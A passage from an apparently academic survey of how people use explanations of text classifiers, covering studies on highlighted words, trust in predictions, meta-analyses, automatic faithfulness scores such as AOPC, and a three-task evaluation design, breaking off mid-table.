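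However, nearly all of the heatmap's benefit seems to have come from participants following the classifier more often, and very little from knowing when to follow it. Lai and Tan measured trust by how often participants gave the same answer as the classifier, which was 78.7% of the time with the heatmap. Participants were correct when they followed a right prediction or rejected a wrong one. The classifier was right 87% of the time, so if participants had followed it with the same probability t whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would have been 0.87t + 0.13(1 − t). For t = 0.787 this gives 71.2%, barely below the 72.5% they achieved.

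A control condition with random highlights supports this. Lai and Tan showed the prediction and highlighted as many words as in the heatmap, but chose them at random. These highlights also raised trust to 73.4%, significantly above the level for the prediction alone. By the same formula, that much trust corresponds to an accuracy of about 67%, so random highlights would produce roughly half of the heatmap's gain in accuracy. The real heatmap raised trust significantly further, so the actual weights had some effect, but it did not make participants noticeably more selective. They followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones in all five conditions that showed a prediction, but the difference was significant only with the accuracy statement and, oddly, with the random highlights.

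Other irrelevant details had a similar effect. Lai and Tan told some participants that the classifier was only 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, while leaving its predictions unchanged. Even the claim of 50%, no better than a coin flip, led to more correct decisions than no claim. The effect largely disappeared when they added that the classifier "is correct 5 out of 10 times". Many people apparently took any accuracy figure as a sign of competence unless they were told what it meant.

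The study is still informative about explanations because it avoids a common doubt, which is whether the explanations reflect the model. The highlighted words came directly from the weights of a linear model, so they were faithful except that they didn't show the weights' signs. Even so, participants made poor use of them, which shows that faithfulness is not enough when the reader doesn't know why a word matters.

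If most of the gain comes from deferring to the classifier, showing people its advice may not be the best way to combine human and AI judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares AI advice and explanations with a scheme that combines independent human and AI judgements. The scheme was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse only on Lai and Tan's data, where people on their own were barely better than chance and so had little to contribute.

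### Teaching people the patterns first

Highlighted words might be more useful to people who have learned what they mean. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) explored this idea with the same reviews. The word "Chicago" counts towards "fake" because people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. A reader who doesn't know this learns almost nothing from seeing "Chicago" highlighted. Lai and colleagues point out that this is typical of tasks in which a model discovers patterns that people do not know, unlike object recognition, where models imitate what people can already do.

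Lai and colleagues ran three experiments with 480 crowdworkers each and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first, participants took a short tutorial and then judged 20 reviews without help. In the tutorial, some read guidelines from the research literature, for example that genuine reviews are more specific about spatial details. Others practised on ten reviews and saw the correct answer, the classifier's prediction and its highlighted words after each one. The researchers chose these ten reviews at random, by submodular pick, or by a new procedure that repeated important words at intervals. Another group received both guidelines and examples.

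Accuracy after the tutorials was about 60%. All five groups did better than people without training, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines group and the random-examples group. Submodular pick, which had worked well for choosing between classifiers, was no better than random selection. Participants' opinions of the tutorials also didn't reliably reflect how much the tutorials helped. In the group with both guidelines and examples, 90% called the tutorial useful, though the group was no more accurate than the others.

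Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 students and found a likely reason for the modest gains. All 12 who had practised on examples were confused about why particular words counted as fake or genuine, and many simply memorised the words.

In the second experiment, all participants took the combined tutorial and then received different amounts of help with each review. Highlighting words in a single colour made no significant difference. Highlighting words in green if they suggested a genuine review and red if they suggested a fake one raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the classifier's prediction, the guidelines and a statement of the classifier's accuracy brought no significant further improvement.

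Lai and colleagues conclude that trained people can do well with signed highlights alone and so keep more control over the decision. That control may be limited, because a linear classifier adds up the weights of the words, so the colours nearly reveal its answer. One fake review in the tutorial had seven red words and three green ones, and a participant could have classified it by counting them. This would also explain why also showing the prediction made so little difference.

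With signed highlights, 26 of 320 participants beat the classifier on their own set of reviews, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. The increase is real, but with only 20 reviews per person, some of the 26 probably beat it by chance.

The third experiment compared three sets of explanations. One came from the linear classifier, which was 86.3% accurate. The other two explained predictions by BERT, a neural language model that was 90.9% accurate on the same task. Lai and colleagues produced one of these with LIME and the other from BERT's attention values, which indicate how strongly it weights each word internally. Participants did best with the linear classifier's explanations, although that model was less accurate. LIME came second and attention last, and training helped with all three.

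The advantage of LIME over attention is hard to interpret. LIME's scores are positive or negative, so its highlights had two colours, while attention values have no sign, so their highlights had only one. Single-colour highlights had made no significant difference in the second experiment. LIME may have done better only because its highlights showed a sign, regardless of which words it picked. The comparison between LIME and the linear classifier is fairer because both used two colours.

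### Pooled results

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles to estimate the average effect of explanations on task performance. All of the studies measured how accurately people chose between options, such as whether a mushroom is edible or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Haag excluded studies in which participants had to predict a model's output, so the results don't directly apply to simulation tasks.

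The estimates are standardised mean differences: the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People given AI predictions and explanations did better than people without any help by 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). This comparison covers about 4,600 participants, but it doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

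The more relevant comparison is between predictions with explanations and predictions alone. The difference was 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16, across about 7,700 participants. If people each judge 20 reviews and get 70% right on average, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would be about one percentage point.

Even that may be an overestimate. Haag rated the studies for risk of bias, for instance from unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where it was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero. The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations,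 but these estimates are too imprecise to rank the three types.

The current evidence therefore suggests that explanations add little, on average, to the accuracy of people who already see an AI's prediction. The effect varies between tasks, however, and conditions were unusually favourable in Lai and Tan's study, which is not among the 33. Their classifier was far more accurate than the participants, who were reluctant to follow a prediction shown on its own. Anything that made them follow it more often, including random highlights, was bound to raise their accuracy. When people and the model are about equally accurate, trusting the model more does not bring this benefit.

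Whether explanations help also depends on what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses one experiment on deceptive hotel reviews and another on the sentiment of texts. In the first, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions. In the second, the explanations did not help much. This is unsurprising, because most readers can tell whether a review is positive without highlighted words, and the explanations contained hardly any useful information beyond what participants' own judgements already reflected.

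Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspect that the usual experiments give people too little chance to learn. They re-analysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Beating the better of the two is a tougher standard than Haag's. Lai and Tan's heatmap group did not meet it, because although the heatmap helped, the group's 72.5% was well below the classifier's 87%.

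Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answer after each case. People who saw explanations without this feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. With feedback they did 0.30 better, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true difference could be zero or negative. Feedback could plausibly help, because people who never learn the right answer cannot find out which explanations accompany bad advice. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

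## Guessing a classifier's output from highlighted words

Lai and Tan's participants could raise their scores by following the classifier. In forward simulation, participants can't do this because they have to guess the prediction without seeing it. Nguyen ran an early crowdsourced version of this task for text. Workers saw a text with 10 or 20 highlighted words and guessed which class the classifier had chosen, whether or not it was correct. Nguyen also checked whether explanations that do better with people also do better on two automatic measures, which need no participants.

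### The texts and the workers

The texts were film reviews, which the classifier sorted into positive and negative, and posts from the Christianity and atheism newsgroups that also appear in the LIME paper. The classifier was a small neural network that was 83.2% accurate on the reviews and 93.9% accurate on the posts. Nguyen took up to 50 texts for each combination of predicted and true class. The network made too few mistakes to fill every combination, so the sample had 162 reviews (62 misclassified) and 144 posts (44 misclassified).

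The highlights came from word omission, gradient saliency, LIME or a random choice of words. Nguyen ran LIME with both 500 and 5,000 altered copies of each text to see how much the extra computation helps, which made five kinds of highlights in all. Each kind marked either 10 or 20 words, and five workers judged every version of every text. In total, 445 workers made 8,100 judgements on the reviews and 406 workers made 7,200 on the posts, at $0.03 per judgement.

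Workers had to pass a quiz first, and one item in five was a test question with an obvious answer, to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention. These questions used a different classifier, so workers got no practice in predicting the network's output.

### Accuracy by method

| Highlights | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 79.8% | 74.0% |
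| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Word omission | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Gradient saliency | 85.1% | 79.0% |

Every method beat random highlights by a wide margin, and LIME improved with more copies. The other three rows lie within two percentage points of each other on the reviews, and their order changes on the posts, so the results don't support ranking them.

Increasing the number of words from 10 to 20 lowered these three methods' scores by one to three points on the reviews but raised them by two to four points on the posts. A few words such as "terrific" often reveal a review's sentiment, so the second ten may only add distractions, whereas the evidence for a post's topic is spread across more words.

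The random baseline is lower than one might expect, given that workers could read the whole text. The network classified 100 of the 162 reviews correctly, so a worker who ignored the highlights and labelled every review correctly would have scored 62%. With ten random highlights, workers guessed "positive" for 65% of the positive reviews and 54% of the negative ones. Evidently most workers, who were paid three cents per review, answered from the highlighted words without reading the reviews closely.

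The 33-point gap between saliency and random highlights may overstate how much saliency highlights help, because random highlights may be worse than none and Nguyen had no group that saw plain text. For the posts, a reader who labelled everything correctly without highlights would have matched the classifier 69% of the time. The best method beat that by only about ten points.

### When the classifier is wrong

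A careful reader can guess the network's output whenever it is right. When it is wrong, a worker can infer its answer only from the highlights, so Nguyen considers the mistakes the most informative cases. The results below are averages for ten highlighted words.

| | Random highlights | Word omission |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, network right | 56.8% | 92.4% |
| Reviews, network wrong | 46.8% | 81.3% |
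| Posts, network right | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| Posts, network wrong | 50.9% | 74.1% |

The results on the posts support Nguyen's view. Word omission added about 7 points when the network was right and 23 when it was wrong, so a study that used only correct predictions would have found the explanations nearly useless. On the reviews, the gain was about 35 points either way, presumably because workers shown random highlights were hardly reading.

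Workers failed to predict some of the network's mistakes even with a good explanation. For one negative review that the network classified as positive, word omission highlighted "unhappy", "hair", "quentin" and "clint", among others. The network had learned from its training data to associate "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews. Most workers didn't know that and guessed "negative".

A post from the atheism group shows the same problem. The highlights included "thank", "mail", "seminary" and "proofs", all of which were more common in the Christianity group, and the network classified the post as "Christianity" with high confidence. Workers guessed "atheism", which is what the text itself suggests. Nguyen thinks workers would have benefited from seeing the counter-evidence, such as the word "atheists", or how often each word occurs in the two groups.

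### Two automatic scores

Both of Nguyen's automatic scores come from deleting words in order of importance. The switching point, already mentioned, is the share of the text that has to go before the prediction changes, so lower is better. It needs only the predicted class. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, uses the probabilities as well. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* to score image heatmaps. Nguyen's version for text is

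AOPC = 1/(K + 1) · ⟨ Σ (f(x) − f(x without words 1 to k)) ⟩, summed over k = 1, …, K,

where f is the probability of the class that the network originally predicted, word 1 is the most important word, and the angle brackets denote the average over all texts. Nguyen set K to 10. The divisor is K + 1 because Samek and colleagues also count the step at which nothing has gone yet, which adds zero to the sum.

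In the speaker review, with K = 2, the probability of "positive" might be 0.85 for the full text, 0.70 without "great", and 0.40 without "great" and "superb". The drops are then 0.15 and 0.45, so the AOPC is (0.15 + 0.45)/3 = 0.20. The prediction flips at the second deletion, so the switching point is again 18%. A worse method might put "sound" and "battery" first. If deleting them lowered the probability only to 0.84 and then 0.82, its AOPC would be (0.01 + 0.03)/3, or about 0.013.

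AOPC can also test counter-evidence. Deleting it should raise the probability of the predicted class, so a good method gets a negative value.

On the film reviews, the scores put the methods in much the same order as the workers did.

| Highlights | Switching point | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4% | 0.008 |
| LIME, 500 copies | 19.7% | 0.213 |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 6.6% | 0.243 |
| Word omission | 6.4% | 0.244 |
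| Gradient saliency | 6.4% | 0.244 |

The automatic scores were therefore a fair guide when the differences between methods were large. Nguyen found that nearly all differences in AOPC for supporting words and in switching point were statistically significant, even tiny ones. But workers showed no consistent preference among the last three rows, so a statistically significant lead on an automatic score may have no practical value.

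### Adding noise to the highlights

Nguyen also deliberately degraded the explanations by replacing two, four, six or eight of the top ten saliency words for each film review with random words from that review, then collected new judgements.

| Words replaced | AOPC | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.263 | 85.5% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.204 | 79.9% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.149 | 75.6% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.085 | 73.8% |
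| 8 of 10 | 0.041 | 64.6% |

Accuracy and AOPC both fell at every step. This is better evidence for the automatic score than a comparison of methods, since only the quality of the highlights changed.

However, AOPC fell faster than workers' accuracy. With six words replaced, AOPC had lost two thirds of its value, while workers had lost only about a third of their advantage over fully random highlights, which gave 53.0%. With only two genuine words out of ten, they were still more than 11 points ahead. Workers know what the words mean, so a single "terrible" among nine irrelevant words is still a strong hint.

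### Do the scores predict human accuracy?

Nguyen correlated the scores with the share of workers who guessed each output correctly, to test whether the scores also work for individual explanations. If they do, the correlation should be negative for the switching point and positive for AOPC. An asterisk marks correlations that differ significantly from zero.

| Network's prediction | Reviews, switching point | Reviews, AOPC | Posts, switching point | Posts, AOPC |
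|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive class, right | −0.144* | 0.156* | 0.134* | −0.161* |
| Positive class, wrong | −0.076 | 0.290* | −0.076 | 0.172 |
| Negative class, right | −0.195* | 0.153* | −0.203* | −0.027 |
| Negative class, wrong | −0.283* | 0.367* | −0.181* | 0.343* |

Nguyen calls these correlations moderate, but even the largest, 0.367, corresponds to only about 13% of the variation in the ranks. They are weak partly because only five workers saw each explanation, so the share of correct guesses can take only six values. On the reviews, AOPC predicted workers' accuracy best where the network was wrong, which fits the idea that workers need the highlights most in those cases.

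Three values for the posts have the wrong sign. One of them, −0.027, is practically zero, but the other two are significant. For correct predictions of the positive class, workers did worse with explanations that scored better. Nguyen suspects that the network relied on spurious features of the newsgroups, which confused people. For example, deleting a word from a message header might change the prediction at once, so an explanation that highlights the word would score very well, even if the word has nothing to do with religion. Workers would do poorly with such an explanation because it faithfully shows what the network used.

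Similarly, *ICE* (2026) found no correlation (absolute value below 0.04) between automatic faithfulness scores and the overlap of explanations with human annotations, using three language models on pairs of sentences. However, this comparison did not measure how well people performed a task.

When the network is very confident in a prediction, more words have to be removed before the prediction changes, so the explanation scores worse. On the reviews, the correlation between confidence and AOPC was −0.865 for saliency. Yet people find confident predictions easier to guess. Nguyen therefore fitted a regression that held confidence and the type of outcome constant. For the reviews, a switching point ten percentage points higher was associated with accuracy 3.7 points lower.

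All these factors together explained only 18% of the variation. The regression also included the explanations with random highlights, which do badly on both measures. Some of the estimated effect must therefore come from the difference between real and random explanations, which is little help in choosing between two real ones.

Another weakness of AOPC as a measure of individual explanations is that its possible range depends on the model and the text, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC*. They imagine two models that each add up four weighted features. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. A perfectly faithful explanation scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second (after dividing by the number of features), because the second relies mainly on one feature. In their experiments, the highest achievable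 score averaged 0.3 for one real model and 0.8 for another on the same data. So Nguyen's higher AOPC values for reviews than for posts don't show that the review explanations were better.

A later experiment found a sharper conflict between automatic scores and human performance. In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) showed workers only the 5 to 40 most important words of a text, with dots in place of the rest, and asked them to name its class. The main part had 400 workers and used only texts the model had classified correctly, so naming the right class was the same as guessing the model's output. On film reviews, integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a neutral reference to the input, had the highest overall score at 82.3%. LIME came last with 39.0%, below random words at 42.9%, even though it had the best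 results on two automatic deletion tests.

These results may not contradict each other, because the automatic ones came from a different study with its own LIME explanations. Lu and colleagues ran LIME with a software library's default settings, and Nguyen's results show how much LIME depends on the number of altered copies. The explanations people found useless might well have failed the deletion tests too. Lu and colleagues' finding that extra words can mislead is more informative. Even with integrated gradients, workers recognised 28 of the 100 reviews from a shorter list of words and then failed with a longer one.

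They also tested misclassified texts with another 400 workers, but scored the answers against the true class. Good highlights for a wrong prediction should lead people to the wrong class, so low scores could mean that the explanations worked. Workers could also answer "I don't know", so subtracting the correct answers from the total doesn't show how often they guessed the model's output.

Automatic scores agreed better with human results in *XForecast* (2024), which tested written explanations of time-series forecasts. Participants drew their own forecasts for 20 series before and after reading an explanation. Explanations that scored well on two automatic measures of usefulness made people's forecasts 5% more accurate, while the others made them 11% less accurate. However, the researchers picked only examples on which the two measures agreed, so they did not test the doubtful cases.

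### What people already believe

Nguyen's workers knew what "terrific" means before they saw any explanation, and the network's outputs mostly matched their own judgments. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) consider this a serious flaw. They argue in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that without a training phase, Nguyen's workers probably relied exclusively on their prior knowledge and beliefs. The results with random highlights suggest a narrower criticism. Workers did not simply label the reviews, or they would have scored higher, but they did have to read the highlighted words in their ordinary sense, which is why "quentin" and "seminary" misled them.

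González and colleagues tested what happens when a model departs from human beliefs. Their 123 participants read a question and a passage from Wikipedia and predicted which words the model would pick as the answer. After each guess, they saw the model's actual answer. One model was good at the task. The researchers had trained the other to pick the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word.

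Without explanations, people matched the rule-following model only 16% of the time and gave the correct answer 48% of the time, so they kept answering the question themselves. Highlights helped with both models, but the better method depended on the model. For the good model, people scored 84% with integrated gradients and 79% with plain gradients. For the rule-following model, they scored 58% with integrated gradients and 69% with plain gradients. Developers most need explanations for models that behave strangely, and a ranking from a study of one sensible model may not hold for those.

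### Setting correctness in advance

Researchers who compare real methods cannot tell how much of a difference in human accuracy comes from faithfulness, because the methods also differ in other ways, such as how many features they highlight. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled correctness directly, using a simulated AI instead of a trained model. They generated curves from random fluctuations and added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place, covering 15% of the curve. The simulated AI always classified the curve by this feature, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation would highlight.

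They placed the heatmap over the peak or valley for a fully correct explanation, and shifted it sideways for less correct ones until only 85%, 70% or 55% of the heatmap overlapped with it. They changed nothing else about the heatmaps. The random fluctuations produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not find the right one without help.

Baer and colleagues assigned 200 participants to the four levels. Each person made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

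| Correctness | Mean accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The researchers decided in advance that a drop in accuracy of ten percentage points, or two more errors in 20, would matter. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, by 14.6 and 16.5 points respectively. It also fell significantly between 85% and 70%, by 8.1 points. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers found no significant drop and could rule out one of ten points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of 6.6 points and a 95% interval from a 14.8-point drop to a 1.7-point gain.

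Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors make no difference. The data fit a simpler account just as well, in which accuracy declines steadily until people are guessing. At 70% correctness, participants were only 4.4 points above chance, so accuracy had little room to drop another ten points. Either way, small differences in correctness among good explanations can matter, even though much larger differences among poor ones may not.

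The averages hide a split among participants who saw fully correct heatmaps. Of these 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test items right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the heatmap. Participants' own impressions were a poor guide to whether they had worked it out, since 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked at 55% correctness, compared with 59% at full correctness.

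Errors hurt performance far more in Baer's experiment than in Nguyen's. With four of ten words replaced, Nguyen's workers kept roughly 70% of their advantage over random highlights. With heatmaps shifted by 30%, Baer's participants kept less than a quarter of their advantage over chance. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because shifting a heatmap and replacing words are different kinds of error. But the difference makes sense, because readers can pick out the meaningful words in a noisy list but can't tell from an unfamiliar curve which part of the heatmap to ignore.

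### Understanding the model or reading the highlights

A worker who sees "great" and "superb" highlighted in the speaker review will correctly answer "positive". The worker may have understood something about the network or may only have noticed that the highlighted words are positive, and the score is the same in both cases. The worker might have no idea what the network would do if "great" were removed.

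Explanations of a predicted class make this shortcut easy. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that such explanations can leak the class, making it look more likely than it is, because they leave out features that count against it. They imagine a model that gives a patient a 52% risk of death. A doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of the notes could miss the signs that point the other way. In forward simulation, leaving "broke" out of the highlights makes "positive" easier to guess, but the worker learns less about how the network weighted the words in the review.

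Treviso and Martins (2020) extend this idea in *The Explanation Game*, treating an explanation as a message from an explainer to a layperson and measuring how often the layperson recovers the classifier's output. They warn that an explainer and layperson who learn together can succeed with a trivial code, such as highlighting "the" for every positive prediction and "a" for every negative one. To prevent this, they barred such common words from the messages and hid the classifier's prediction from the explainer for much of its training.

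Highlights can reveal the model's answer even more directly in reading comprehension, where the answer is a piece of the passage and the highlights may mark it. González and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and such marking could explain some of the improvement with their rule-following model.

Baer and colleagues prevented this shortcut by using a heatmap that showed which part of the curve the AI used, but not whether it contained a peak or a valley. Participants had to examine the curve and learn what the two shapes meant. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 could describe the right pattern. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported none. Some of these 11 may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words, since curves are hard to describe. Others may have learned to associate a highlighted shape with a class without realising that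 this was the whole rule.

Nguyen's data can't settle the matter for text, because workers always saw highlights on the text when they guessed the classifier's output for it. Hase and Bansal (2020) object to this design in *Evaluating Explainable AI* and use separate texts for explanation and testing, so people have to apply what they learned to texts without highlights.

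## The design of a study with three tasks and nine methods

In two of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's three tasks, participants see only a few fragments that an explanation method has picked out of a document, so they can't read the document and classify it themselves. Hase and Bansal instead remove the highlights when they test people.

The tasks match three purposes of explanations: revealing how a model behaves, justifying a prediction, and helping people investigate a prediction the model is unsure about. The doctoral thesis *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lertvittayakumjorn, 2021) covers the same three purposes before turning to ways for people to debug text classifiers using explanations.

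### Task 1: choosing the more reasonable model

Participants see a text, the class that two classifiers predicted for it, and up to three highlighted fragments of the text for each classifier. They pick the classifier that seems more reasonable and say whether they are confident, or state no preference. The correct choice is the classifier with higher accuracy on test data. Both classifiers must predict the same class, because otherwise participants could compare the predictions and ignore the explanations.

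The task imitates the position of a developer who has no labelled data to measure accuracy with. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni assume that a poor classifier is more likely to rely on words that don't distinguish the classes, and that a good explanation shows this. In the speaker review, the explanation might highlight "great", "superb" and "battery" for one classifier, and "sound", "after" and "week" for the other.

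The assumption can fail for a single text. A classifier that is better on average may still rely on odd words in one review where the worse one relies on sensible words, and a faithful method would lose points for showing this. Even a perfectly faithful method would therefore probably fall short of the maximum score, by an unknown amount. Participants also have less information than in the LIME experiment, where they saw six posts before choosing between two classifiers.

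In the closest precedent, *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) showed 54 crowdworkers heatmaps from two image classifiers that had both recognised the object in a picture. The workers rated how reliable one classifier was relative to the other, from −2 to 2. The more accurate classifier's average rating was 1.27 with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni scored answers on the same five-step scale with the values halved, but they also included cases that both classifiers got wrong.

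### Task 2: guessing the class from three fragments

This task uses only the better classifier, and only texts for which its highest class probability is above 0.9. Participants see up to three fragments of evidence and nothing else. They either guess the class of the source document and say whether they are confident, or state no preference. An answer counts as correct if it matches the class the classifier predicted, even if that prediction was wrong.

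The speaker review would not qualify because its probability is 0.85. If the probability were 0.95, the method would get full marks for showing a participant "great", "superb" and "battery", even though the buyer was dissatisfied, because the participant would surely answer "positive", whereas a participant who saw "the", "after" and "a" could only guess.

The task is a stricter form of forward simulation than Nguyen's, because Nguyen's workers could also read the full text. It tests whether an explanation is class-discriminative, a term from Selvaraju and colleagues for evidence that points to the predicted class and not to the others. They had tested this property with photographs that each contained two kinds of object. A heatmap showed the evidence for one kind, and 43 crowdworkers had to say which. The workers were right 61% of the time with the sharpened Grad-CAM and 44% of the time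 with guided backpropagation, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni set the threshold high to avoid texts whose evidence is unclear because the text is ambiguous or the classifier is weak. As a result, the classifier was sure of every wrong prediction in this task. They suggest that a convincing explanation of such an error could help developers understand the classifier's weakness and write new training examples to correct it.

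Like Nguyen's task, this one can penalise a method for faithfully reporting a misleading word such as "quentin".

### Task 3: deciding an uncertain case

The third purpose concerns a system that passes difficult cases to a person along with its own analysis. The task uses texts for which the better classifier gives every class a probability below 0.7. Participants see the predicted class, the probability of every class, and up to three fragments each of evidence and counter-evidence. To keep the question simple, the counter-evidence appears as evidence for the other classes. Participants guess the text's true class without seeing the full text.

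For example, one abstract in the study's appendix describes an algebraic theory intended for artificial intelligence, and its correct category is computer science. The classifier gave mathematics a probability of 0.55, physics 0.34 and computer science 0.11. The n-gram version of LRP identified "replaced by a lattice" as evidence for mathematics and "to artificial intelligence" as counter-evidence. A participant who noticed the second fragment could overrule the classifier and answer correctly.

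Someone deciding such a case at work would read the abstract. Hiding it makes participants depend on the explanation, which helps in comparing methods, but it also removes the most useful information a real decision-maker has. A good score therefore doesn't show that the method would help someone who can see the text.

### What the scores mean

A confident answer scores 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. An unconfident answer scores 0.5 or −0.5. "No preference" scores 0, but Task 3 does not include this option because participants can use the probabilities when the fragments don't help. Each method's score is the average over its questions.

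Suppose three people answer the same question. One is correct and confident, one is correct but unsure, and one is wrong and confident. Their average score is (1 + 0.5 − 1)/3, or about 0.17. It is low even though two of the three were right, because the confident mistake cancels the confident correct answer.

The average score mixes accuracy with confidence. A method scores 0.5 if everyone is right but unsure, or if everyone is confident and three quarters are right. A developer might well prefer the first outcome, since nobody is misled.

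The meaning of a zero score also depends on the task. With two options, random guessing averages zero. With three classes, a random guess is wrong two thirds of the time, so confident guessing averages −0.33, and a participant who doesn't know the answer scores higher on average by stating no preference.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni chose the texts for every task so that half of the predictions were right and half were wrong. In the uncertain cases, someone who confidently accepts every prediction gains a point for each right one and loses a point for each wrong one, and so ends up with zero. Unlike in Lai and Tan's study, participants therefore gain nothing by deferring to the classifier. A method can only score well above zero if its fragments help people tell the right predictions from the wrong ones.

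The even split made the displayed probabilities less useful than they would be in practice. With two classes, the highest probability is at least 0.5. Predictions with a highest probability below 0.7 should therefore be right about 60% of the time if the probabilities are accurate, but in the study they were right only half the time.

### The text classifier

All the classifiers in the study are convolutional neural networks (CNNs) of a type that *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) made popular for text. Such a network works in four steps to scan a text for short phrases that help tell the classes apart.

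1. The network replaces each word with a list of numbers, 200 per word in this study. The lists come from GloVe, a ready-made collection in which words with similar uses have similar numbers, and they stay fixed during training.
2. Small pattern detectors called filters slide over the text. A filter of width h looks at h neighbouring words at a time and calculates c = f(w · x + b), where x contains the numbers for those words, w contains the filter's learned weights, b is a constant called the bias, and f turns negative results into zero. A high value means that the phrase fits the filter's pattern.
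3. The network keeps only the highest value from each filter and discards the rest. This step is called max pooling.
4. Ordinary layers of neurons turn the remaining values into a probability for each class.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 50 filters each of widths two, three and four, and kept only the highest value from each filter. A text of any length therefore becomes a list of 150 values, which they call v. The speaker review has 11 words, not counting punctuation, and so ten two-word phrases. A width-two filter that responds to praise might give 0.6 to "great sound", 0.9 to "superb battery" and lower values to the other eight, in which case only the 0.9 would go into v.

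Each value in v thus belongs to one n-gram, a phrase of n neighbouring words in the text. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, point out that the final layers receive only the filters' scores for these phrases, not the phrases themselves. An explanation method for this type of network can therefore find which values in v mattered and then look up the phrases they came from.

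### Two collections of texts and two worse models

The reviews came from a collection that Zhang, Zhao and LeCun built from about 35 million Amazon reviews for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015). According to *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), one- and two-star reviews count as negative and four- and five-star reviews as positive. Three-star reviews are left out because some are not clearly either. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni drew 100,000 reviews at random for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing.

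They built the other collection themselves from abstracts on arXiv, a server for scientific preprints. The classes are computer science, mathematics and physics, and they removed abstracts that belonged to more than one. They report 6,000 abstracts for training, 1,500 for validation and 10,000 for testing. These numbers are apparently per class, at least for testing, since their appendix reports results for 10,000 test abstracts from each field.

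The abstracts are easier to classify because a single keyword is often enough to determine the category, whereas many reviews mention both good and bad points. The better classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90 on the reviews and 0.94 on the abstracts.

Task 1 also needed a worse classifier for each collection, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni weakened the two in different ways. For the reviews, they stopped training after one pass through the data, which lowered the F1 score to 0.81. The better classifier was trained for eight passes.

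For the abstracts, they used as many training examples as before but took them from one narrow subfield per class: computation and language for computer science, dynamical systems for mathematics, and quantum physics for physics. The F1 score fell to 0.85. This classifier correctly identified only 74% of the computer science abstracts, compared with 93% for the better one, and it assigned about 12,500 abstracts to mathematics, though only 10,000 belonged there. A network whose only computer science examples are about language is probably more likely to classify an abstract about algorithms as mathematics.

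The second fault seems easier to spot from highlights. A network trained only on quantum physics may rely on a few specialised terms or, in other abstracts, on words unrelated to the subject. The undertrained review classifier learned from the same reviews as the classifier it is compared with and still gets about four in five right, so its highlights may include many of the same words. Neither fault is as obvious as the reliance on message headers in the LIME experiment.

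### Five algorithms in nine versions

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni count nine explanation methods, which include two random baselines and two algorithms that appear twice.

| Algorithm | Selects single words | Selects n-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Yes | Yes |
| LIME | Yes | No |
| LRP | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes |
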